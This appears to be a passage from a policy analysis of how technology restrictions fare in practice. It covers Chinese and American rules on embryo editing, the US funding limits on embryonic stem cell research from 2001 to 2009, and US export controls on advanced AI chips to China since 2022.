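Cloning and editing faced the same weak rule in China, but as far as anyone knows, scientists broke it only for editing. The most plausible reason is that cloning is technically harder. An edited embryo is an ordinary IVF embryo with an extra injection, and He Jiankui reportedly used only about a dozen embryos before the twin pregnancy. He also had willing couples, in which the father had HIV. One case cannot establish the cause, but it suggests that China's guidelines would not have stopped a determined scientist from cloning a child if cloning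 had worked as well as editing.

The Chinese government did not loosen the rule after He Jiankui broke it. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum fine for a clinic, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). The court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, because no law made it a crime to create gene-edited babies.

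Since 1 March 2021, anyone in China who illegally implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years, China Daily reports. In July 2024 the science ministry barred all clinical research on heritable genome editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* (2024).

The Chinese State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which took effect on 1 May 2026, counts altering an embryo and implanting it as clinical research. It forbids research on techniques that are banned or raise serious ethical problems, and requires hospitals to keep records permanently when research involves offspring. The government could therefore permit such research later without creating a new system of supervision.

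### Start-ups looking abroad

For about a decade, a clause in the United States federal spending bill has stopped the FDA from considering trials with edited embryos. Starting a pregnancy with one is therefore illegal in practice. Congress has to renew the clause every year, so opponents can defeat it by keeping it out of one year's bill. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee soon put it back.

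At least three American companies announced or explored plans to edit embryos for pregnancies in 2025. One, Bootstrap Bio, closed late that year, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against heritable editing. Another, Manhattan Genomics, closed after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in March 2026 and said it would operate only in the United States. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company was testing its technology on cells in New York in September.

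Bootstrap had considered working in Honduras. Undark reports that its chief executive, Chase Denecke, spoke in an interview of possible trials on adults there. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that the company might start pregnancies there in 2026 or 2027. Bootstrap closed before starting any trials or pregnancies there.

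*The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reports that the third company, Preventive, is still pursuing embryo editing. Its backers include the family office of OpenAI head Sam Altman. Katherine Long of The Wall Street Journal said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the company was considering research in the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. She also reported that executives had privately spoken of a couple willing to take part. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said the company would not attempt a birth until research had shown the method to be safe.

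Embryo editing is not ready for clinical use. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University edited human embryos with a gentler tool that does not cut through both strands of DNA. Most of the embryos were still mosaics, meaning their cells did not all have the same DNA, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it could pass an embryo whose other cells carry errors. Mosaicism is a narrower problem than the faulty resetting in clones. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited embryos, told Undark that a well-funded company could probably solve mosaicism for particular diseases.

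The medical market for embryo editing is tiny, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, covering 19 disorders, that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Some entrepreneurs hope to sell parents editing for height or intelligence instead. Editing may not work well for such traits, which depend on many genes, but far more parents could be interested in it than in cloning.

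Private rules add another barrier. The Broad Institute, which controls patents on several editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them to make heritable changes in people. That could deter a company with American investors, but a patent has no force in a country where the institute does not hold one. The spending clause also has limited reach, since it restricts what the FDA may consider but does not stop an American couple from having an edited embryo implanted abroad and coming home for the birth.

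## US limits on embryonic stem cell funding, 2001 to 2009

The United States also used its control over federal spending to restrict embryonic stem cell research. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's 200 or more cell types, and they keep copying themselves in a dish, so one embryo can supply many laboratories with a *line* of identical cells. Scientists hope to use them to replace tissue lost to diseases such as Parkinson's and type 1 diabetes. Adult stem cells, such as the blood-forming cells in bone marrow, can turn into fewer cell types.

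James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Extracting them usually destroys the embryo, which many people regard as a human life. Since 1996, the Dickey–Wicker amendment, a clause in the annual health spending act, has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. Thomson therefore used money from a company, Geron.

The Clinton administration decided the clause did not cover research on cells that somebody else had already extracted. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited grant applications for this research. It had awarded none when the new Bush administration put the programme on hold.

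### What the 2001 policy allowed

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. Bush said of the embryos used to create them that "the life or death decision has already been made". Federal money could not pay for making or studying new lines. The policy did not ban any of this work, which companies, charities and state governments could still fund.

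Few university scientists could ignore the policy, because most of their money came from the federal government. Bush had said that more than 60 lines would qualify, but *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that only 21 had done so five years later. Scientists had grown all 21 on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in patients, and a study of nine approved lines found serious abnormalities as they aged. Like the fixed limits on encryption keys and computer speeds, the fixed cutoff date became more restrictive as the technology improved. Scientists with federal grants had to study newer lines in a separate laboratory.

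The policy's stated aim was to keep taxpayers' money from encouraging the destruction of more embryos. It achieved this from its first day until its repeal in 2009. It is harder to tell whether the policy also reduced American research or drove scientists abroad.

### Measuring the American shortfall

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared embryonic stem cell research with a field the policy did not affect, RNA interference (RNAi), which is a way of switching off particular genes. A count of American stem cell papers before and after 2001 would not have isolated the policy's effect, because the field was new and growing almost everywhere. RNAi was a useful comparison because Americans had pioneered it, both fields took off in 1998, and their methods were so different that scientists were unlikely to switch between them.

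Furman and colleagues selected 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a June 2001 NIH report, and 51 on RNAi from a list by a company that sold RNAi research supplies. They counted the papers that cited these each year until 2007, and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. Scientists normally cite the discoveries they build on, so citations give a rough measure of follow-on research.

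The method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that American laboratories at first publish 100 papers for every 100 foreign ones in both RNAi and stem cells, and later publish 90 in RNAi but only 53 in stem cells. The RNAi figure suggests that the stem cell figure would have fallen to 90 anyway, as science spread around the world. The shortfall is therefore 37 out of 90, or 41 per cent.

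These numbers are invented, but 41 per cent is the actual estimate for 2002 to 2007. The full calculation also adjusts for the year, the age of each original paper and how often scientists tend to cite it. The yearly estimates show a sharp fall followed by a partial recovery.

| Year | US shortfall relative to RNAi |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 36% (weak evidence) |
| 2000 | 11% (not significant) |
| 2001 | 51% |
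| 2002 | 58% |
| 2003 | 60% |
| 2004 | 33% |
| 2005 | 26% |
| 2006 | 34% |
| 2007 | 21% (not significant) |

The decline in 2001 came too early for the August policy to have caused much of it, since Furman and colleagues say that a project takes about six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the decline to uncertainty after the November 2000 election. That is plausible, but it means the estimates reflect the whole political climate, not only the policy. The gap in 1999, when Clinton was still president, is another reason for caution, though it may be due to chance.

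The size of the shortfall also depends on the comparison, and Furman and colleagues tried two other comparisons. Compared with papers printed next to the stem cell papers in the same journals, American research was 46 per cent short in 2002–03 and 22 per cent short in 2004–07. Compared with research on adult and animal stem cells, it was 36 per cent short in 2002–03 and showed no shortfall afterwards.

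Furman and colleagues distrust the last comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic stem cells to other kinds. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger, and the shortfall was smaller than in the other two comparisons. It may have been smaller because the policy discouraged American stem cell research in general, or because the United States was losing ground in stem cells for other reasons. All three comparisons still show a substantial drop in 2002–03.

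None of this measures how much research moved abroad. American output can fall relative to foreign output because research moved, because it stopped, or because foreign governments spent more. If most of the lost American research had moved, the world total should have held up. Furman and colleagues estimate that worldwide stem cell research in 2002–07 was 8 per cent higher than expected from a comparison with RNAi research, but the margin of error runs from about 44 per cent lower to twice as high.

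### How American research recovered

The 25 leading American universities lost about 33 per cent of their expected output on average, compared with 46 per cent at other American institutions. After 2003, the leading universities recovered almost completely, while the others recovered only in part. Scientists told Furman and colleagues in interviews that the policy hurt most where people depended on federal grants, and that famous universities could find other money.

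Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept its embryonic cell work physically separate from federally funded research. Furman and colleagues think, based on publicised gifts and company spending, that private money for embryonic stem cell research roughly matched public money in these years. Private money was a substitute for federal funding from the day the policy began, since Geron had paid for the original discovery, but only some laboratories could get enough of it.

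Foreign collaboration also helped American researchers work around the limits. Output from purely American teams fell the most, while output from teams that included foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. An American researcher could leave the restricted part of a project to a partner in a country such as Israel and do the rest at home, so some of the work could move abroad without anyone emigrating.

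State governments were slower to fund embryonic stem cell research. In November 2004, California voters approved Proposition 71 with 59 per cent of the vote, authorising about $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the sale of bonds, and the first grants, worth $12.1 million, came only in April 2006. New Jersey had already awarded $5 million in December 2005. Connecticut promised $100 million over ten years, and Illinois and Maryland offered smaller sums. For comparison, the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, out of roughly $550 million for stem cell research of all kinds.

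State money therefore cannot have started the recovery that Furman and colleagues date to 2004, but it probably helped to sustain it. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, compared states by when they began funding. Publication trends were similar until about 2007, after which output grew quickly in the states that had begun in 2005–06 and fell in those that offered no funding. California produced 30 per cent of American papers and Massachusetts 12 per cent, but both were strong in biology long before 2001, so state funding cannot explain all of their output.

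### Counts that disagree

Other researchers have looked for the American lag in different ways. Owen-Smith and McCormick searched for papers by keyword in *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006) and found that the American share began to fall in 2001. Levine compared 16 countries in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (2008), using the 1,112 papers that had cited Thomson's discovery by the end of 2006, the 1,951 that had cited the first RNAi paper, and those that had cited any of 50 other prominent biology articles from 1998.

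The United States produced 36 per cent of the papers related to embryonic stem cells, 47 per cent of those on RNAi and 46 per cent of the general set. Americans therefore wrote about 56 stem cell papers for every 100 foreign ones, 37 per cent fewer than the 89 they wrote for every 100 foreign papers on RNAi. This gap is close to the estimate by Furman and colleagues, though Levine did not compare the years before and after the policy. He adds that some of the gap may reflect a shift into companies, which have less reason to publish.

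Britain, Israel, Singapore and China published the most stem cell papers relative to their output in biology generally. Singapore's share of stem cell papers was 8.8 times its share of biology papers generally, and Israel's was 6.5 times. All four countries had long allowed scientists to make new stem cell lines and had put public money into the field.

Vakili and colleagues, however, concluded that after a brief lag the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and found American authors on 34 per cent of them, compared with 31 per cent for other stem cell research and 34 per cent for RNAi.

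Much of this disagreement comes from the studies' end dates. An early shortfall followed by a recovery is clear in data ending in 2006 or 2007 but has little effect on a total to 2010, because scientists published most of the papers in the later years. The studies also counted different things. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers worldwide on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery. Furman and colleagues recorded 442 American papers citing their 16 articles by the end of 2001, so most of these must have been related work that did not use the cells. The early drop is therefore better evidence about related research than about research on the cells themselves, which had barely begun.

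The findings again conflict for the years just after the repeal. *The race is on* reports that publication by American laboratories was slowing relative to publication by foreign ones between 2008 and 2010, while *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* reports no decline in the American contribution.

A total can also hide changes in the kind of research scientists did. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) reports that the policy reduced American work on deriving new lines, which requires embryos. Vakili and colleagues put this reduction at about 6 per cent relative to other American research on the cells. Countries with looser rules specialised in derivation from 2002 to 2005, often with American co-authors. The policy therefore seems to have slightly reduced the destruction of embryos in American laboratories, while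 laboratories abroad did more of the derivation.

### Roger Pedersen and the job offers

The best-known scientist to leave was Roger Pedersen, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. In July 2001 he announced that he would move to Cambridge University in September to continue his research "with public support". Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reports that he had suspended his privately funded work on new stem cell lines in April. Britain's Medical Research Council arranged a fast grant for him under a scheme that offered up to £1 million. The council had already helped bring a stem cell researcher from Harvard to Oxford, and said that several other researchers had approached it.

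Pedersen announced his move more than three weeks before Bush's speech, so he was reacting to uncertainty about the rules, not to the final policy. This fits the early drop in 2001 that Furman and colleagues found. His case does not show that many others followed him, and scientists move for many reasons. Miodrag Stojkovic, who had helped to clone a human embryo in Newcastle, left permissive Britain for Spain in 2006, partly because he felt a colleague had taken too much credit.

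In the autumn of 2005, Levine surveyed 1,033 American stem cell scientists and received 365 usable replies. A few months later he put similar questions to biochemists and physiologists who did not use stem cells and received 1,029 usable replies. Among laboratory heads, stem cell scientists were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have received a job offer in the past year and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). About 12 per cent had both a foreign and a domestic offer.

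These figures count job offers, so they don't show how many scientists moved. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes Levine's own warning that "too few international offers were reported to draw firm conclusions". Stem cell research was also a fashionable new field, and universities compete for people in such fields regardless of the law. Only about 35 per cent of the stem cell scientists in the survey had ever worked with human embryonic cells, although many more expected to.

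Stem cell scientists were more clearly drawn to other US states than to other countries. California accounted for 34 per cent of the job offers they received, compared with 11 per cent of those received by scientists in other fields, before its programme had paid out any grants. Among stem cell laboratory heads, 34 per cent thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent in other fields. After Levine adjusted for age, tenure and other factors, stem cell scientists in states that restricted the research rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale. When he asked laboratory heads which of eight factors would matter most in a decision to move, 37 per cent chose the strength of the network of collaborators and 15 per cent chose state funding.

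Later studies also found that permissive rules predicted where stem cell scientists wanted to work. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012) reports this for American states, at least in the field's early years, and *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* reports it for countries. The second study also found that China appealed mainly to scientists of Chinese origin. But preferences are weaker evidence than actual moves. The anecdote and the data both indicate that the politics of 2001 unsettled scientists and made some think about leaving, but the data do not show that large numbers left the country.

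### Stem cells without embryos

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team at Kyoto University turned mouse skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In 2007 his team and Thomson's separately did the same with human cells. Scientists call these cells *induced pluripotent stem cells*. Making them does not destroy an embryo, and they can be made from the patient's own cells, which should reduce the risk of rejection.

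Bush's policy did not apply to induced pluripotent stem cells, so an American laboratory could study them with an ordinary federal grant. They greatly eased the dispute, because opponents of embryo research could now support a promising alternative and scientists had less need for new embryonic lines. Scientists still needed embryonic cells as a standard for judging the new ones. The new cells came too late to explain the American recovery that began in 2004.

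### What the funding limit reveals about bans

Under the funding limits, American scientists could stay at the same university and run the same experiment with a donor's money, or move to California. A national ban would have removed both options, so it would probably have reduced domestic research more and given scientists a stronger reason to emigrate. The small number of scientists known to have left the country is therefore poor evidence that few would leave under a ban.

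Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, as constrained. Most of the ten banned at least some embryonic stem cell research. These countries had clearly smaller shares of embryonic stem cell research than of other stem cell research or RNAi. In embryonic stem cell research, Americans chose foreign partners from countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as from constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. This suggests that legal bans hold back research at home. Other factors also contributed. Levine found that France and Japan also lagged in RNAi, which nobody had restricted, and that countries doing badly in stem cells tended to have long political arguments and uncertain rules, whatever they finally allowed.

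The effect of a funding limit also depends on how much the research costs. A few rich donors could match a federal programme of $24 million a year, but they could not easily have done so in a field that needed billions. A funding limit in such a field might work much more like a ban.

### The reversal in 2009 and the pause in 2026

Congress tried to loosen the policy. In May 2005 the House passed a bill that would have allowed federal funding for research on new stem cell lines from embryos left over after fertility treatment. The Senate passed it on 18 July 2006, and Bush vetoed it the next day. The policy no longer had majority support in Congress, but it could continue as long as the president supported it.

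The limit was not relaxed until President Barack Obama ended it entirely by executive order on 9 March 2009. NIH approved the first new lines that December. The Dickey–Wicker amendment stayed in force, so federal money could pay for research on new lines but not for making them. A federal judge halted the funding in August 2010, but an appeals court soon allowed it to resume.

The limit has since returned in a milder form. On 23 January 2026, NIH (2026) asked the public whether newer methods could reduce or replace the use of human embryonic stem cells. Meanwhile, it stopped reviewing applications to add lines to its registry, which lists the lines that federal grants may support. As in 2001, scientists can use federal money for approved lines but not new ones, though the registry now holds hundreds of lines instead of 21.

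NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, described the pause as temporary, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. It was still in force when the consultation closed on 24 April. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which represents nearly 5,000 scientists and others in the field, asked NIH to lift it. Its published response calls embryonic cells the "gold standard" for a cell's ability to become any other type. *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026) reports that FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, made the same request.

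Others want NIH to go further. The Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) describes a letter in which 17 members of the House and six senators asked the agency to halt the use of embryonic stem cells altogether. The 1996 clause is partly named after one of those senators, Roger Wicker.

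## US controls on advanced AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Developers use these chips to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. AI chips are a good test of whether a chokepoint can keep a restriction working, because they have several chokepoints. Encryption software had none, and the one in supercomputers weakened as second-hand machines spread.

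According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the controls aim to keep China from getting computing power that would help its military modernisation and surveillance, partly because AI models can help design weapons. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader effort to limit the resources Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, civilian as well as military. The narrower military aim may be harder to achieve, because a weapons laboratory might need only a few hundred chips, few enough to smuggle, while a company training a leading model needs tens of thousands.

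### Who can make an AI chip

A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip with specialised software, most of it American. A factory then prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer and cuts it into *dies*. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced dies.

TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to project the design onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML and Japan's Nikon also make older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Factories need many other machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, and these come mostly from American and Japanese companies.

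An AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make almost all HBM.

China has its own company at most of these stages. Huawei designs chips, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT makes memory. But SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it must print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process used to make Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made machines to close this gap before 2030.

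### How US rules reach foreign factories

The United States claims authority over many products made by foreign companies such as TSMC, ASML and SK hynix. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, explains the two rules that allow this in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024). Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product needs an American licence if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts. Under the *foreign direct product* rule, a product with no American parts can still need a licence if its maker used American technology or software, or equipment derived from either.

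Every advanced chip factory outside China uses American equipment, so a chip that a Chinese company designs and has made in Taiwan may need an American licence to go to China. A foreign factory that ignored this could lose its supply of American machines and spare parts. Since 2022, American citizens and residents have also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when no American goods are involved. American toolmakers soon withdrew engineers from Chinese plants.

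The United States can make a rule by itself and have foreign companies obey it. But Wolf argues that unilateral controls eventually fail because they give American companies and their foreign competitors a reason to develop the technology elsewhere, without American content. How quickly that happens depends on the technology.

### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The US government wrote to Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022 to limit their exports, and issued a general rule on 7 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). It acted without its allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and components.

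The rule set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992. The second limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, because training a large model requires thousands of them to work together.

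The first substitute came from Nvidia, the company the rule was meant to restrain. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's computing performance but had slower connections between chips. Nvidia later sold the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip, the H100.

Lithography machines were a different problem because the United States did not make them. Since 2019, the Dutch government had refused to let ASML export extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China, but China could still buy advanced deep ultraviolet machines. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict more equipment. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and a Dutch licence requirement for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines followed in September. Neither country named China in its rules.

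Chinese factories used the time before the deadline to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, though ASML attributed much of the rise to old orders that it could finally fill. The machines that arrived in time remain useful to SMIC, but it still has no EUV machine.

In October 2023 the United States revised the rule. It no longer exempted chips with slower connections to other chips, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. It also added a limit on performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers from getting round the rule by combining many small chips, as they had got round the MTOPS limits by linking slower computers. The revised rule also required licences for exports to many more countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or parent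 company was in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant comments on the first version of the controls. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The bureau replied that it "shares concerns about imposing unilateral controls". A companion rule covered more chip-making equipment and extended those licence requirements to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

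In December 2024 the United States first restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, including HBM made in other countries. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that the United States also added two new foreign direct product rules and put 140 more companies and other organisations on its list of restricted buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had by then stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. The bureau had hoped to prevent similar stockpiling of chipmaking machines in 2022.

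### The worldwide rule and the H20

Each earlier revision had pushed Chinese buyers towards third countries. The Biden administration responded in January 2025, in its last week in office, with the *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the trained weights of some AI models.

Industry objected to the AI diffusion rule, as did partner countries that would have faced limits. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

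This caused confusion about older requirements. Quartz (2026) describes reports that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the US government issued guidance that such subsidiaries had needed a licence since November 2023 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that passed through these subsidiaries between those dates.

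Policy on direct sales to China changed even more often. After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed the H20, another chip for China. It scored about 2,400 on the arithmetic measure, compared with about 15,800 for the H100, but its memory was slightly faster. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, which depends more on memory.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. In July the government agreed to allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from them. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

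In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, the government reviews applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, checks on the customer and proof that American buyers have enough chips.

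The H20 decision of July 2025 only reversed a restriction that was three months old. The H200 rule is the first to loosen the original 2022 restriction, because it made it possible to export a chip with more than three times the processing performance allowed under that restriction.

### Chips that never enter China

Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres. The older rules covered shipping a chip but barely addressed who used it over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's rented computing power at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the first figure is right, Chinese companies were renting more computing power abroad than Huawei would make in all of 2026.

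Congress had seen the problem. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The administration acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

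Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings.

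Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains three other changes. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the customer is American, because of the risk that chips will be diverted. Foundries, which make chips for other companies, have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not restricted when its designer is in a country to which exports need a licence. This closes a gap that had mattered a great deal, since Huawei had obtained dies from TSMC despite the controls. The rule also formally ends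 the AI Diffusion Rule, but still requires licences for some of the countries that the earlier rule's drafters were worried about.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, according to estimates by the consultancy SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. These figures do not by themselves show that China's domestic industry was growing, because Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, uses two dies, so the stockpile could have supplied more than 1.4 million of them, which exceeds the total for both years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that output would have been much lower without the stockpile.

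Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown by source of memory. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by their arithmetic performance relative to an H100, which is 0.76 for the 910C and about 0.5 for the newer 950 models.

| Chip | Number | Memory | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
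| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 327,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The total of 862,000 is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. About 43 per cent of it depends on foreign memory, most of which Huawei cannot replace legally once the stockpile runs out. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

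The Ascend 950 is weaker than the older 910C in this table, probably because Huawei had to change manufacturers. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none drops exponentially as its area grows. Suppose that 40 per cent of dies the size of the 910C's, about 665 square millimetres, had no defects. At the same defect rate, about 58 per cent would have none at 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei chose for the 950. Huawei could use larger dies when TSMC made them with its better process, but it now has to rely mostly on SMIC.

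Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing fast. CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory and get 9 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 100 times. In 2026 the corresponding figures were 73 and 2.7, for a combined advantage of about 200 times. Even an optimistic forecast for 2030 would give Huawei at most 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

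The figure of 1 per cent is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's output. It leaves out chips made with smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR, which use a slower type of memory and make up most of Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei's output is also larger relative to Nvidia's, at 3.2 per cent in 2028, when measured by how fast the chips can move data, which is often what limits a model in use. The figure also excludes other Chinese companies that make AI chips, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba. None of these adjustments comes close to closing the gap with Nvidia.

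Smuggled finished chips add to China's supply. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggled sales go unreported. Even the upper end is small compared with the millions of chips Nvidia sells each year, though it would be ample for a military laboratory.

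### Horinger and Colossus 2

Data centres provide a separate check on production estimates. In an Epoch AI study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the equipment inside could produce. From this they estimated how much power the equipment could use, and then how many Ascend chips would use that much.

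Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them were running. Cottier and Bye estimate that the chips in operation were equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, with a range of about 3 to 12 per cent.

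China has plenty of electricity and built the halls quickly, so a shortage of chips appears to be limiting the site. But a country can spread its chips over many sites, and Cottier and Bye found two other sites in China that may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison shows how much computing power a Chinese company can gather in one place, which matters most for training the largest models.

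### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese models have lagged American ones by months, though they would be years behind if computing power alone decided quality. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names three American sources that helped Chinese developers keep up: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. Training a new model to imitate those outputs, called *distillation*, takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

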